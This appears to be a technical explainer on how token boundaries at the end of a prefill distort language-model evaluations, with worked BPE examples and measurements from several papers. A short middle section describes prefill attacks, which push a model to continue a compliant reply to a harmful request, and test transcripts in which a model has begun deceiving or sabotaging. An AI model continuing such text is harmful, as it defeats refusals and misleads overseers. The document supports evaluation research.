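# How token boundaries distort prefill-based evaluations of language models

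## How a prefill becomes tokens

In many evaluations of language models, the evaluator writes a prefill, which is the start of the model's answer or part of its reasoning, and lets the model continue from there. The evaluator types characters, but the model works on tokens, the fixed pieces of text in its vocabulary. A token has to end where the prefill ends, even though running text might never have a token boundary at that point. This mismatch can change what the model writes next, and therefore the result of the test.

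### Tokens and the next-token distribution

A token is often a word or part of a word, but it can also be a punctuation mark, a run of spaces or a single byte. A vocabulary typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, each with a numeric token ID. The tokenizer, a program separate from the model, encodes text as a sequence of IDs and decodes IDs back into text. Mistral AI's documentation page *Boundaries and Token Healing* gives an invented example in which "Hello, how are" becomes 432, 523, 87, and the model might then predict 75, which decodes to "you".

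The model uses the token IDs so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, called the next-token distribution. The software around the model picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of each token's probability given everything before it. For three tokens, it is P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂).

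A language model receives tokens rather than letters, so two token sequences that spell the same sentence are different inputs and can produce different next-token distributions.

### Byte-pair encoding on one short word

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE began in 1994 as a data compression method, and language researchers adopted it in 2016 (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*). Its training phase produces an ordered list of merge rules, and its encoding phase applies that list to new text.

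A toy corpus from Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* is small enough to work through by hand. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts open models and the software to run them.) The corpus contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. Training starts from single letters, counts every pair of neighbours, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and counts again. The first three rounds go like this:

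| Rule | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g | 20 | ug |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | un |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug |

The pair p + u is initially the second most frequent, with 17 occurrences. Once "ug" exists, the p in "pug" is followed by "ug" instead of a bare u, so the count for p + u drops to 12 and the pair gets no rule in these rounds.

Now the tokenizer freezes the list and uses it, always in the same order. To encode "hugs":

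1. Split the word into letters: h, u, g, s.
2. Apply rule 1 wherever it fits: h, ug, s.
3. Try rule 2. There is no u followed by n, so nothing changes.
4. Apply rule 3: hug, s.

The word "hugs" becomes two tokens, "hug" and "s". Real tokenizers apply a much longer list of merge rules in the same way, and many start from bytes instead of letters so that they can encode any text. The order of the rules matters because BPE never undoes a merge, so an early rule can use up a letter that a later rule would have needed.

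Before merging, nearly all modern tokenizers split the text into chunks, a step called pretokenization. Merges happen only within a chunk, so no token can span two chunks. A typical rule starts a new chunk at each word and includes the space before it, which is why many vocabularies contain tokens like " world", with the space in front.

Pretokenization usually works from left to right, but some of its rules depend on later text. Hayase and colleagues describe tokenizers that group digits from the right. With groups of three, "1234" splits into 1 and 234, and "12345" splits into 12 and 345. Later text can also change how spaces are encoded. In the tokenizer of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, two spaces on their own encode as a single token, but they encode as two one-space tokens when a 0 follows them. The right tokens for a piece of text can therefore depend on what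 comes after it, which is a problem for a prefill because it has to be encoded before the rest of the answer exists.

### One string, several token sequences

Decoding loses information. With the ten tokens of the toy vocabulary (seven letters and three merges), three different sequences decode to "hugs":

- hug, s
- h, ug, s
- h, u, g, s

The encoder produces only "hug, s", so that sequence is the canonical tokenization of the word and the other two are non-canonical. In general, a token sequence T is canonical if encode(decode(T)) = T, meaning that turning it into text and encoding that text again gives back the same tokens. Hayase and colleagues call such sequences "valid".

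OLMo 2's tokenizer encodes "Hello world" as "Hello" and " world". If a user types only "Hello wor", the tokenizer produces "Hello" and " wor", the canonical encoding of that shorter string. If the model then adds the token "ld", the text correctly reads "Hello world", but the tokens are "Hello", " wor" and "ld", and the tokenizer never puts "ld" after " wor". Developers train models on the tokenizer's output, so models see hardly any non-canonical sequences in training. Such sequences can therefore have a large effect on the next-token distribution.

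The toy tokenizer has the same gap. If the prefill stops after "hu", no merge rule applies, so the tokenizer encodes it as h, u. Every way of finishing the word from there is non-canonical, because neither "ug" nor "hug" can form once the u is already a separate token.

Hayase and colleagues prove that a BPE token sequence is canonical exactly when each pair of neighbouring tokens is canonical. If the prefill and the continuation are each canonical on their own, only the pair of tokens where they meet can be non-canonical. The proof covers only the merging step, and pretokenization rules that look ahead can make this test fail, as happens with the two spaces before a 0. The result also does not hold for Unigram and WordPiece, two alternatives to BPE.

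Most of the models that matter for this kind of research use BPE. According to the same paper, the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral, OLMo and Phi families and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS all use one of two common BPE implementations. Details still vary between tokenizers. Llama 3's, for instance, has some tokens that its merge rules can never build, and it uses a shortcut to emit them when a whole chunk matches a vocabulary entry. Working out merges by hand is therefore a poor way to predict what a particular tokenizer will do, though it helps in understanding the mechanism.

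### Where the prefill sits in a chat transcript

A chat model is still a next-token predictor. Its developer fine-tunes it on conversations in a fixed layout, called the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Most templates do this with special tokens, which are vocabulary entries that represent an event, such as the start of a document or the end of a turn, rather than text.

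When a user sends a question, the software wraps it in the template and adds the markers that open the model's turn. The model then generates tokens until it produces the one that closes the turn. With a prefill, the software places the evaluator's text directly after the opening markers and leaves the turn open, so the model continues that text as if it were the start of its own answer.

Anthropic's guide to its Claude API, *Using the Messages API*, defines a prefill as text that the caller writes in an assistant message at the end of the conversation. In the guide's example, the user asks which of three lettered options is the Latin word for ant, and the caller prefills "The answer is (". With the output capped at one token, Claude Opus 4.5 returns "C". Researchers also use the word for text they insert deeper in a turn, for example after reasoning that the model wrote. An invented assistant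 message earlier in the conversation is not a prefill, because the model starts a new turn instead of continuing that message.

A token boundary at the start of a prefill is mostly safe. Tokenizers separate out special tokens before pretokenization and merging, so no merge can cross one. The boundary also matches the fine-tuning data, where the model's answers began right after the same special tokens.

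This depends on the markers being special tokens, or on the developer having encoded each turn separately. According to Mistral AI, if a template marks turns with ordinary strings in brackets and the developer encodes the whole conversation at once, the closing bracket of the user's turn can fuse with the beginning of the answer. Mistral's remedy was to encode the user's and assistant's parts separately and then join the token sequences. The tokenizer behind the earliest Mistral models adds a space at the start of everything it encodes, so with this method each answer in the template began with a space that nobody had typed. An evaluator who rebuilds such a template by hand and leaves out the space will start the prefill with different tokens from those the model saw in training.

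Templates that end in ordinary whitespace are the other exception. Some end with a newline after the last special token. The special token keeps that newline from merging with the text before it, but nothing separates the newline from the prefill. This is usually harmless if the prefill starts with a letter, since pretokenization tends to separate a newline from the word after it. A prefill that starts with another newline is riskier, because many vocabularies have a single token for two newlines in a row, and the encoder may merge the template's newline with the prefill's.

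The end of a prefill has no such protection because no marker follows it. The last token ends where the supplied text ends, and whatever the model adds must begin with a new token. Mistral AI says that its remedy, encoding the turns separately, solves the boundary problem around the template's markers, but that a prefill brings the problem back.

### What evaluators use prefills for

The oldest use of prefills is scoring fixed answers. The evaluator supplies a question and an answer stem, then compares the model's probabilities for the allowed options or takes the letter the model generates next.

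In a prefill attack, the attacker makes a harmful request, writes the first line of a compliant reply in the model's turn, and checks whether the model continues it instead of refusing. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) compares such attacks across many recent models and many different openings. Most earlier studies tried only a few of each.

Safety researchers also write transcripts in which the model has already begun to deceive someone or sabotage a task, and measure how often the model continues to do so.

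The last use of prefills is editing a chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. A researcher changes a step or cuts the reasoning short, lets the model continue, and checks whether the final answer changes.

All of these put off-policy text into the model's turn, meaning text the model did not generate there. This can change the model's behaviour even without any tokenization effect, which makes the effect of the token boundary hard to isolate.

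### Which models still accept a prefill

As late as November 2025, Anthropic recommended prefills to its customers. Its prompting guide suggested starting Claude's turn with a curly bracket to get bare JSON, or with a character's name in square brackets to keep a role-play on track. However, the *Claude Platform release notes* list prefills as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.6, first doing so on February 5, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, Claude 4.6 and all later models, along with Claude Mythos Preview, reject a request that ends in a prefilled assistant message and return an error stating that the conversation "must end with a user message".

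Claude 4.5 and earlier models still take prefills, but Anthropic has retired most of them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retired on November 30, 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 as due to be retired on January 22, 2027. That leaves Claude Haiku 4.5 as the only prefill-capable model with active status on the platforms Anthropic runs. Cloud partners set their own retirement dates. For these older models, the interface rejects a prefill that ends in whitespace and turns off thinking whenever a request contains a prefill.

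A caller can still write earlier assistant turns for the newest Claude models, so a test can show them a fabricated history of bad behaviour as long as a user message follows. This differs from prefilling because the invented turn is complete and presumably closed by the template's own markers, so the model never has to continue from unfinished text.

Editing these models' reasoning is even harder. Anthropic's API returns an error if a caller alters a thinking block in the latest assistant turn and sends it back. With Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, callers also never receive the raw thinking to edit, since Anthropic returns at most a summary.

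Much of this research therefore uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers who run these models on their own hardware assemble the whole token sequence, and no server checks who wrote the last turn. They can inspect the tokens on either side of the boundary and read the full next-token distribution. The sample responses in Anthropic's guide contain text and token counts but no token IDs or probabilities, so an outside evaluator who prefills Claude Haiku 4.5 cannot tell from such a response where the token boundaries fell.

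Results from one model may not hold for another, because a string that ends on a token boundary in one tokenizer may end in the middle of a token in another. Tokenizers can differ even between models from the same company. Anthropic estimates that the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same text than its predecessors, so many of its token boundaries fall in different places.

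## Why a forced boundary shifts the next-token distribution

The token boundary at the end of a prefill is harmless for a particular continuation if the tokenizer would have put one there anyway, which gives a simple test:

encode(prefill + continuation) = encode(prefill) + encode(continuation)

Tokenizing two pieces of text together can produce a different token sequence from tokenizing them separately and joining the results. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are you going to finish that?* that the joined sequence resembles the model's training data only when the two match, because that data contained only canonical sequences, which are the ones the tokenizer produces from the full text.

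With the toy tokenizer, the prefill "hug" and the continuation "s" pass because they produce the tokens hug, s whether they are tokenized together or separately. The prefill "hu" and the continuation "gs" fail because they produce hug, s when tokenized together but h, u, g, s when tokenized separately.

A failure usually means that the prefill has ruled out a token, here "hug", that would have spanned the boundary. If the tokenizer looks ahead, a failure can also occur without such a token. For example, when OLMo 2 tokenizes two spaces followed by a 0, the tokens before the boundary change even though none crosses it.

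Xu and colleagues call the resulting distortion the partial token problem, Hayase and colleagues call it the prompt boundary problem, and other researchers call it "tokenization bias". The last term can mislead because *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) uses it for a different effect, which is how much a trained model's probability for a string changes when the tokenizer's vocabulary includes that string as a single token.

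### The boundary as evidence

In canonical text, the tokenizer has already made every merge that its rules call for. A model trained on such text therefore learns to use both the letters a short token spells and the fact that the text after it did not merge with it. Lundberg and Ribeiro (2023) gave an early explanation along these lines in *The Art of Prompt Design*. The version of their post in the documentation of Guidance, a software library for controlling model output, demonstrates the problem on a web address.

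When a 3-billion-parameter StableLM model received a prefill ending in a link cut off after "http:", it continued with a space and then "//www.google.com", which breaks the link. StableLM's tokenizer has a single token for "://" and uses it in complete web addresses, so a lone colon token after "http" is strong evidence that two slashes do not come next. When the prefill stopped one character earlier, at "http", the model produced a normal address.

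Ending the prefill at "http" causes a less visible distortion. The vocabulary also contains "https" as one token, so an "s" is unlikely to follow a separate "http" token. Lundberg and Ribeiro drew five random samples from this prefill, and all five were plain http addresses. When they allowed either token, four samples out of ten were https. These are small samples. An evaluator could easily miss this kind of distortion because each output looks fine on its own.

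### A two-letter example

The effect is easiest to calculate in a language with two letters. Suppose a text is an endless string of As and Bs, each chosen by a fair coin flip. The vocabulary is A, B and AB, and whenever a B follows an A, the tokenizer merges them into AB. For example, AABB becomes A, AB, B.

A text starts with B half of the time, and its first token is then B. A quarter of the time it starts with AB, which gives the token AB. In the remaining quarter it starts with AA, and the first token is A. The same probabilities hold after a token B or AB, because the next letter is then a fresh coin flip.

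The next-token probabilities change after a token A. The tokenizer makes A a separate token only when another A follows it in the text, so the next token must start with A. It is either A or AB, with equal probability.

| Position | Next token A | Next token AB | Next token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of text, or after AB or B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| After A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Now an evaluator supplies the text "A" as a prefill. The next letter should be B with probability 1/2. But the tokenizer encodes the prefill as the token A, and a model that has learned the table perfectly gives B a probability of 0, so it always writes another A. In this language the error lasts for one letter, and each letter after the extra A is again equally likely to be A or B, but in English one wrong letter usually leads to a different word.

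Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024) use a similar example in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models*, with AA as the merged token. They stress that even a perfectly trained model has this bias, so more training data cannot remove it.

They also tested the idea on a six-layer model with the GPT-2 architecture and an eight-token vocabulary, which they trained on randomly generated text. Each letter in the text was A or B, with probabilities that depended on the three letters before it. With ordinary prompting, the model's next-letter probabilities were far from the true ones. When the researchers corrected for tokenization, without retraining the model, its probabilities closely matched the true ones. The model had therefore learned how the letters behave, and the error came from how it was prompted.

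### What ordinary sampling computes

An evaluator who supplies text wants to know how the model would continue that text, whatever tokens it happens to consist of. The quantity to calculate is:

P(continuation | prefill) = P(text starts with prefill + continuation) / P(text starts with prefill)

Both terms on the right are prefix probabilities, meaning the total probability of every text that starts with the given string. A language model assigns probabilities to token sequences, so computing a prefix probability requires summing over the string's coverings. These are the token sequences that spell out the whole string and stop at the first token that reaches or passes its end. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan et al., 2024) proves that the sum over canonical coverings is exact if the model gives non-canonical sequences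 zero probability.

In the two-letter language, the text "A" has two coverings, the token A and the token AB. Each has probability 1/4, for a total of 1/2. The text "AB" has one canonical covering, the token AB, with probability 1/4. Dividing 1/4 by 1/2 gives 1/2, the correct probability that the letter B follows "A".

Ordinary sampling skips the sum. It encodes the prefill, keeps that one token sequence, and computes:

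P(continuation tokens | prefill tokens)

Forcing a token boundary at the end of the prefill excludes every covering whose last token runs past that point. In the two-letter language, this excludes AB, and therefore every text in which B comes next.

In real text, the dropped coverings can have almost all of the probability. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) lists the coverings of "Hello, worl" for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The covering that ends in the single token " world" has 98.2% of the probability. But GPT-2's tokenizer encodes the prefill with a separate "l" at the end, and the model's most likely continuation from there produces "Hello, worlwide".

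Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift for an ideal model, one that matches its tokenized training data exactly. Let "boundary" stand for the event that the encoding of the full text begins with exactly the prefill's tokens. For any continuation x:

P(x | prefill tokens) = P(x | prefill text) × P(boundary | prefill text, x) / P(boundary | prefill text)

If x would always have merged with the end of the prefill, the middle factor is 0, so the result is also 0. If x would never have merged, the middle factor is 1, and dividing by the last term makes x more likely than it should be. In the two-letter language, the probability of the letter A rises from 1/2 to 1.

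A continuation can therefore pass the safety test and still have the wrong probability. The prefill "A" followed by "A" passes, since both sides encode as A, A, but its probability doubles because the competing continuation has disappeared. In the web address example, plain http links also passed the test but were probably too frequent. The whole next-token distribution is right only if every continuation with a meaningful probability passes. An evaluator can test a short list of fixed answers, but open-ended generation has too many possible continuations to check one by one.

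### Two cases from real models

Trained models rarely give an impossible continuation a probability of exactly 0, because softmax, the last step of the computation, turns the model's scores into probabilities and gives every token at least a little. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that models therefore leave some probability on non-canonical sequences that could never occur in their training data.

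Language models usually give little probability to next tokens that would make the sequence non-canonical. Hayase and colleagues measured how much OLMo 2's prediction loss improves when software blocks all such tokens. They report loss in nats, and each extra nat divides the predicted probability by about 2.7. Blocking reduced the loss of the 1-billion-parameter model by about 0.0003 nats per byte, from a total of 1.056, and that of the 7-billion-parameter model by about 0.0002. Both models had learned almost perfectly which token sequences the tokenizer produces, and the larger one had learned this slightly better.

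Xu and colleagues give an English example using Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. Their prefill is " natural language processin", and the obvious next letter is "g". The tokenizer splits the end of the prefill into " process" and "in", but encodes the complete word as the single token " processing". After the prefill, the model gives "g" a probability of only 0.002.

The researchers also report how likely each spelling is after " natural language":

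- The single token " processing" has a probability of 0.788.
- The tokens " process" and "in" together have a probability of 0.0000135.

On these figures, the string-level probability of "g" should be close to 1, because nearly all text that starts with " processin" comes from the single token " processing". Although the model has learned the phrase well, it has also learned that this word is never tokenized as " process", "in", "g", so it gives "g" a probability near zero after the first two tokens.

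The split version of the whole phrase is about 30 million times less likely than the canonical one, but that ratio overstates the effect on the next token. Most of it, a factor of about 58,000, comes from the low probability of " process" and "in", which the evaluator has already supplied. The remaining factor of about 500 comes from the low probability of "g" itself.

Hayase and colleagues also tried the prefill "Hello wor" on OLMo 2 1B. The model gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005. When the prefill is just "Hello", it gives the token " world" a probability of 0.03, which is 60 times higher, so adding three correct letters makes the intended text less likely. If the model takes the most likely token at each step after "Hello wor", it writes "l" and then a comma.

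With true string probabilities this could not happen. The chain rule splits the probability of " world" into two steps:

P(" world" | "Hello") = P(" wor" | "Hello") × P("ld" | "Hello wor")

No probability is greater than 1, so the last term is always at least as large as the term on the left. Since " world" has a probability of at least 0.03 after "Hello", "ld" should have at least that probability after "Hello wor". Ordinary sampling gives a far lower probability because the evaluator has also added a token boundary after "wor". The letters make "world" more likely, but the boundary is evidence that the word is something else, and here that evidence is stronger.

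A single space can have the same effect. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and the model assigned " one" a probability of 0.98 and continued with "one-eyed man is king". When they added a space to the end of the prefill, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005, and the model wrote about "ills of the world" instead. The tokenizer normally puts a space and the word after it into one token, so a space on its own is evidence against nearly every ordinary word coming next.

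Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues define the problem as a change in the relative odds of two possible continuations when the text they both begin with is moved into the prefill. Those odds should stay the same. In the proverb, " one" and " ills" both begin with a space, and moving that space into the prefill reversed which was more likely.

The size of the distortion in different models and kinds of text has to be measured, but these examples show why more capable models are not necessarily less affected. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models fit their tokenizer more closely, which makes them more confident that a token like "g" cannot come next.

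### Odd tokens earlier in the context

The boundary effect concerns the next token the model will write, and it can occur even when the prefill's own tokens are canonical, as they are for "Hello wor". Non-canonical tokens already in the context can cause a different problem. For instance, software might place " wor", "ld" in the middle of a long prefill that ends safely at a later word. The prefill's ending then doesn't push the model away from the right next token, but the model may still misinterpret the earlier word or behave differently than it would have with the usual tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that instruction-tuned models often handle such input well, though *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds large differences between languages, models and tasks.

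A model can understand non-canonical tokens and still show the boundary effect. Zheng and colleagues found that models kept writing canonical tokens even when their input was non-canonical. A model can thus understand " wor", "ld" as "world" but still not write "ld" after " wor". Xu and colleagues also distinguish between understanding non-canonical text and generating it, and describe the two sets of findings as complementary.

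If the model writes "ld" after "Hello wor", the non-canonical token pair stays in its context and may influence the rest of the answer.

Odd tokens and forced boundaries have separate effects, which take different comparisons to measure. A researcher can isolate the effect of odd tokens by encoding the same text in two ways and ending both versions at the same safe boundary. For the boundary effect, the researcher can keep the prefill in its canonical form and compare the model's ordinary next-token distribution with the string-level probabilities for the same text.

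## Which prefill endings are affected, and how strongly

The distortion that a prefill's ending causes in the next-token distribution depends on the tokens in the vocabulary and on what the model would otherwise write next. For common endings, evaluators can predict both well enough to sort the endings by risk in advance.

| The prefill ends in | Usual risk | Continuations that lose probability |
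|---|---|---|
| A complete English word | Low | Longer words with the same beginning |
| Part of a word | High | The rest of the intended word |
| A space | High | Almost any ordinary word |
| A colon | High before a list | A new line, or sequences such as "://" |
| A full stop | Moderate | A new line or paragraph |
| An opening bracket or quotation mark | Varies | More punctuation, sometimes a word |
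| A line break | Varies by tokenizer | A second line break, or indentation |

### Complete words and trailing spaces

A prefill that ends with a complete English word is usually safe because pretokenization attaches each space to the word after it. *Peek2* (2026) shows how the pattern behind GPT-4's tokenizer, which Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 adopted, splits text: "Lorem| ipsum| dolor| sit| amet|." A prefill that ends after "dolor" matches a split the tokenizer would have made anyway, as long as a space comes next.

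Even a prefill that ends after a whole word can make some continuations unlikely. Lundberg and Ribeiro, in the Guidance documentation, checked the 10,000 most common StableLM tokens and found that about 70% are the beginning of a longer token. For example, a prefill ending in " process" makes "processing" unlikely. But an evaluator who stops after a whole word normally wants that word to be complete, so this bias rarely does harm.

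With some tokenizers, a prefill that ends on a complete English word can still cut a token in half. GPT-4's pattern splits "it's" before the apostrophe, but the newer GPT-4o pattern keeps the whole contraction in one chunk, so a prefill ending in "it" may make "'s" less likely. Some experimental tokenizers also have tokens that cross spaces. In *SuperBPE*, Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) trained tokenizers that can encode common phrases such as "by the way" as single tokens.

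A trailing space is much riskier, as the proverb about the blind showed. Guidance's *Token healing* page gives another GPT-2 example. In "This is a fine day.", the word " fine" with its leading space is token 3734. After the prefill "This is a ", which ends in a space, the model would need token 38125, "fine" without the space, which is much rarer in training data.

Anthropic doesn't allow prefills to end in whitespace, which prevents this problem on the Claude models that still accept them, though its guide gives no reason for the rule. For example, the prefill "As an AI assistant, I " returns an error because it ends with a space.

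The rule against trailing whitespace still allows other risky endings, including the curly bracket that Anthropic once recommended for JSON output. It can also replace one risky ending with another. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "Here is the requested summary:" followed by a line break among the prefills that customers used to skip introductions. The rule requires callers to remove the line break, which leaves the prefill ending in a colon.

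### Punctuation and line breaks

In many current tokenizers, a punctuation mark and the line break after it can form a single token. The source code of the tokenizer library *tiktoken 3.5.1* (Docs.rs) lists the pretokenization patterns for GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and 3, DeepSeek-V3 and newer Mistral models. Each pattern has a rule that matches an optional space, then one or more punctuation marks or symbols, then any line breaks that follow directly. For example, GPT-4o's pattern keeps a percent sign and the line break after it together (*Faster Superword Tokenization*, 2026). The older pattern for GPT-2 and GPT-3 puts the line break in a separate chunk.

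Sharing a chunk makes a combined token possible but doesn't guarantee one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) confirms that the model's vocabulary contains tokens that combine punctuation and line breaks. It warns that these tokens can bias the model when a multi-line prompt doesn't end with a line break, especially in few-shot evaluations, where the prompt contains several worked examples. The design is still in use, as the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that Trinity Large adopted DeepSeek-V3's main pattern.

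Suppose a model would follow "Here are the steps:" with a line break 90% of the time and with text on the same line 10% of the time. If the tokenizer always merges the colon with the line break, a separate colon token appears only before text on the same line. A prefill that stops at the colon ends in that separate token, so an ideal model will continue on the same line every time.

DeepSeek's remedy was to split some of the combined tokens at random during training, so that the model also sees a separate colon before a line break. If the developers split a share r of them, the probability of a line break in the example becomes:

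0.9r / (0.9r + 0.1)

With r at 10%, this is about 47%, much better than zero but still well below the correct 90%. DeepSeek does not disclose the share it used, and Xu and colleagues note that its report includes no experiment isolating the effect of the splitting.

Ending a prefill with a full stop causes a milder version of the problem. After a complete sentence, a chat model can write another sentence, start a new paragraph or end its answer. Only the line breaks before a new paragraph can merge with the full stop, because another sentence would begin with a space and the end-of-turn marker is a special token. The prefill should therefore make the model too likely to continue the paragraph or end its answer. This is inferred from the patterns and has not been measured.

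Adding a single line break doesn't necessarily help, because the vocabulary may also have a token for a full stop and two line breaks. The model is then less likely to leave a blank line.

When a prefill ends in a bracket or quotation mark, the effect depends mostly on which character should come next. StableLM's vocabulary has 34 tokens that begin with a colon and 27 that begin with a space and an opening square bracket, including the colon alone and the space and bracket alone. One of the 27 also includes a quotation mark. Lundberg and Ribeiro gave the model a sentence containing the example ["like this"] and ended the prompt with another opening bracket. The model repeated the words but left out the quotation marks.

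The character before the bracket can matter too. Under GPT-4's pattern, a word can share a chunk with one character directly before it, usually a space but sometimes a punctuation mark. A bracket at the start of a line can therefore merge with the word after it. If a space comes before the bracket, the space and the bracket form a chunk without the word.

These checks need a published tokenizer, and Anthropic has not published the pretokenization rules for Claude. *TokEval* (2026) approximates them using only the token counts from Anthropic's API. One of its probes counts the tokens in two strings, both separately and joined. If the joined string has fewer tokens than the two separate strings combined, the two strings share a chunk.

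### How much each ending costs in code

*Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (Athiwaratkun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of prompt endings on the same programming tasks. The researchers gave a model the start of a function and part of a correct solution, let it finish the function, and ran tests on the result. In the control condition, they cut the prompt back to the last complete word. This left the model slightly less of the solution to work from, which should have made the task harder.

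The results below are for StarCoder, an open code model from 2023. They show the percentage of solutions that passed the tests.

| Where the prompt stops | Python | Python control | JavaScript | JavaScript control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a word | 30 | 53 | 31 | 51 |
| Inside a run of punctuation | 45 | 58 | 24 | 46 |
| After a space between words | 54 | 57 | 44 | 47 |
| After a line's indentation | 17 | 49 | 45 | 48 |
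| Inside a run of whitespace | 32 | 49 | 48 | 50 |

Stopping inside a word or a run of punctuation lowered scores substantially in both languages. Stopping at a space between words lowered them by only about three points, so the extreme probability shifts seen in single examples do not always lead to large losses on a task. Indentation had a far larger effect in Python, where it is part of the syntax.

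Line breaks lowered some scores even in the unmodified benchmark. StarCoder's tokenizer often merges a line break with the indentation after it, and many of the prompts ended in a line break. Correcting for the boundary, without changing the model or the tasks, raised StarCoder's pass rate from 27.2% to 44.0% on the JavaScript tasks and from 7.5% to 42.5% on the Python tasks. The Go score stayed at 30.8%.

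### How often natural endings split a token

People are unlikely to end a prefill in the middle of a word on purpose, so Xu and colleagues looked at places where a person might reasonably stop. They measured the share of these places that fall inside a token, which they call the misalignment rate.

The Chinese data came from 1,000 Wikipedia entries. Chinese is written without spaces, so a standard program identified the word boundaries. Across seven tokenizers, between 14% and 25% of these boundaries fell inside a token. The number of Chinese tokens in a tokenizer's vocabulary did not predict the rate. Llama 3 has 4,301 and Tencent's Hunyuan has 45,131, but both had rates of nearly 25%.

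German puts spaces between words but forms long compounds, such as "Eigelb" (egg yolk) from "Ei" and "gelb". Its misalignment rate was 38% for Llama 3 and 37% for Hunyuan, but below 9% for the other tokenizers, with Gemma lowest at 3%.

For code, the researchers checked the position after every punctuation character in samples from six programming languages. With six of the seven tokenizers, between 50% and 68% of these positions fell inside a token, depending on the language. Gemma's rates were lower, from 16% to 33%. Code often has several punctuation marks in a row, as in "():", and most tokenizers can merge them into a single token.

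These rates apply to prefills that stop at a random word or punctuation boundary. An evaluator who always stops at the end of a sentence may face a higher or lower risk.

### The repeat-after-me test

Xu and colleagues measured the effect on a model's output using a task with only one right continuation. They asked the model to repeat a sentence or a piece of code exactly, and supplied the beginning of the repetition as a prefill. They ended the prefill only at word or punctuation boundaries that fall inside a token.

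Each case has two prompts. The word-aligned prompt ends at a word boundary that falls inside a token, and the token-aligned prompt ends just before that token. For example, one Chinese sentence begins 它是一个 ("It is a"), and the tokenizer encodes the last three characters, 是一个 ("is a"), as one token. The word-aligned prompt ends after 它是 ("It is"), and the token-aligned prompt ends after 它 ("It"). Qwen3-32B left out "a" when given the word-aligned prompt but repeated the sentence correctly when given the token-aligned one.

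The accuracy measure is the share of cases in which the model, always taking its most likely token, correctly completes the split token. With the token-aligned prompt, it has to write that token's text in full. The other measure is the difference in log-probability:

log P(correct next token | word-aligned prompt) − log P(whole token | token-aligned prompt)

Every model's accuracy fell by at least 60 percentage points with the word-aligned prompt. That prompt contains more of the answer, so without any boundary effect a model should do at least as well with it. The paper does not state the base of its logarithms, but natural logarithms fit its summary of the results, so the table gives the drops in nats. A drop of 7.49 nats divides the probability by e^7.49, or about 1,800.

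| Text | Model | Accuracy, token-aligned | Accuracy, word-aligned | Drop in nats | Probability divided by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen3-32B | 93.9% | 15.4% | 7.49 | 1,800 |
| Chinese | Hunyuan 4B | 94.0% | 16.4% | 7.04 | 1,100 |
| German | Qwen3-32B | 89.5% | 16.4% | 6.61 | 740 |
| German | Gemma 3 4B | 96.6% | 17.8% | 6.17 | 480 |
| German | Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4% | 27.1% | 4.18 | 65 |
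| German | Mistral Nemo | 89.0% | 17.8% | 4.15 | 63 |
| German | OLMo 2 7B | 85.2% | 22.4% | 3.65 | 38 |
| Code | Qwen3-32B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 7.53 | 1,900 |
| Code | Mistral Nemo | 99.8% | 5.0% | 6.92 | 1,000 |
| Code | OLMo 2 7B | 99.3% | 6.7% | 6.85 | 940 |
| Code | Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 5.2% | 6.83 | 930 |
| Code | Gemma 3 4B | 99.6% | 4.0% | 2.26 | 10 |

Gemma's result on code shows why both measures are useful. The probability of the right token fell only about tenfold on average, but that was enough to make another token more likely in nearly every case. An evaluator who samples from the model would see the right continuation more often than one who always takes the most likely token.

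In each family with several sizes, the larger models lost at least as much as the smaller ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have learned their tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly, but they did not test this directly. The main results only cover models up to 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how the largest current models behave.

### From repetition to open-ended answers

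The repetition task shows that where a prefill ends can by itself make a model fail at something it otherwise does almost perfectly. But the accuracy figures apply only to prefills that split a token. For Qwen 3, about 20% of Chinese word boundaries fall inside a token. If the other 80% cause no loss, ending prefills at random word boundaries would reduce accuracy by roughly 16 points on average, compared with 79 when every prefill splits a token.

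Xu and colleagues also tested tasks closer to ordinary use, translating from English and completing code from a description. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 51% to 16% in Chinese, from 56% to 15% in German and from 71% to 5% in code. Several continuations can be right in these tasks, but only the reference text counts as correct, so a good alternative translation is scored as a failure.

Some errors in the repetition task barely change the meaning. In one Chinese sentence, the model replaced one word for "in" with another. Other errors change the meaning, as when a German sentence about stone steps became one about stone slabs. In an open-ended answer, the first kind of error might make no difference, while the second could lead the model to write about something else.

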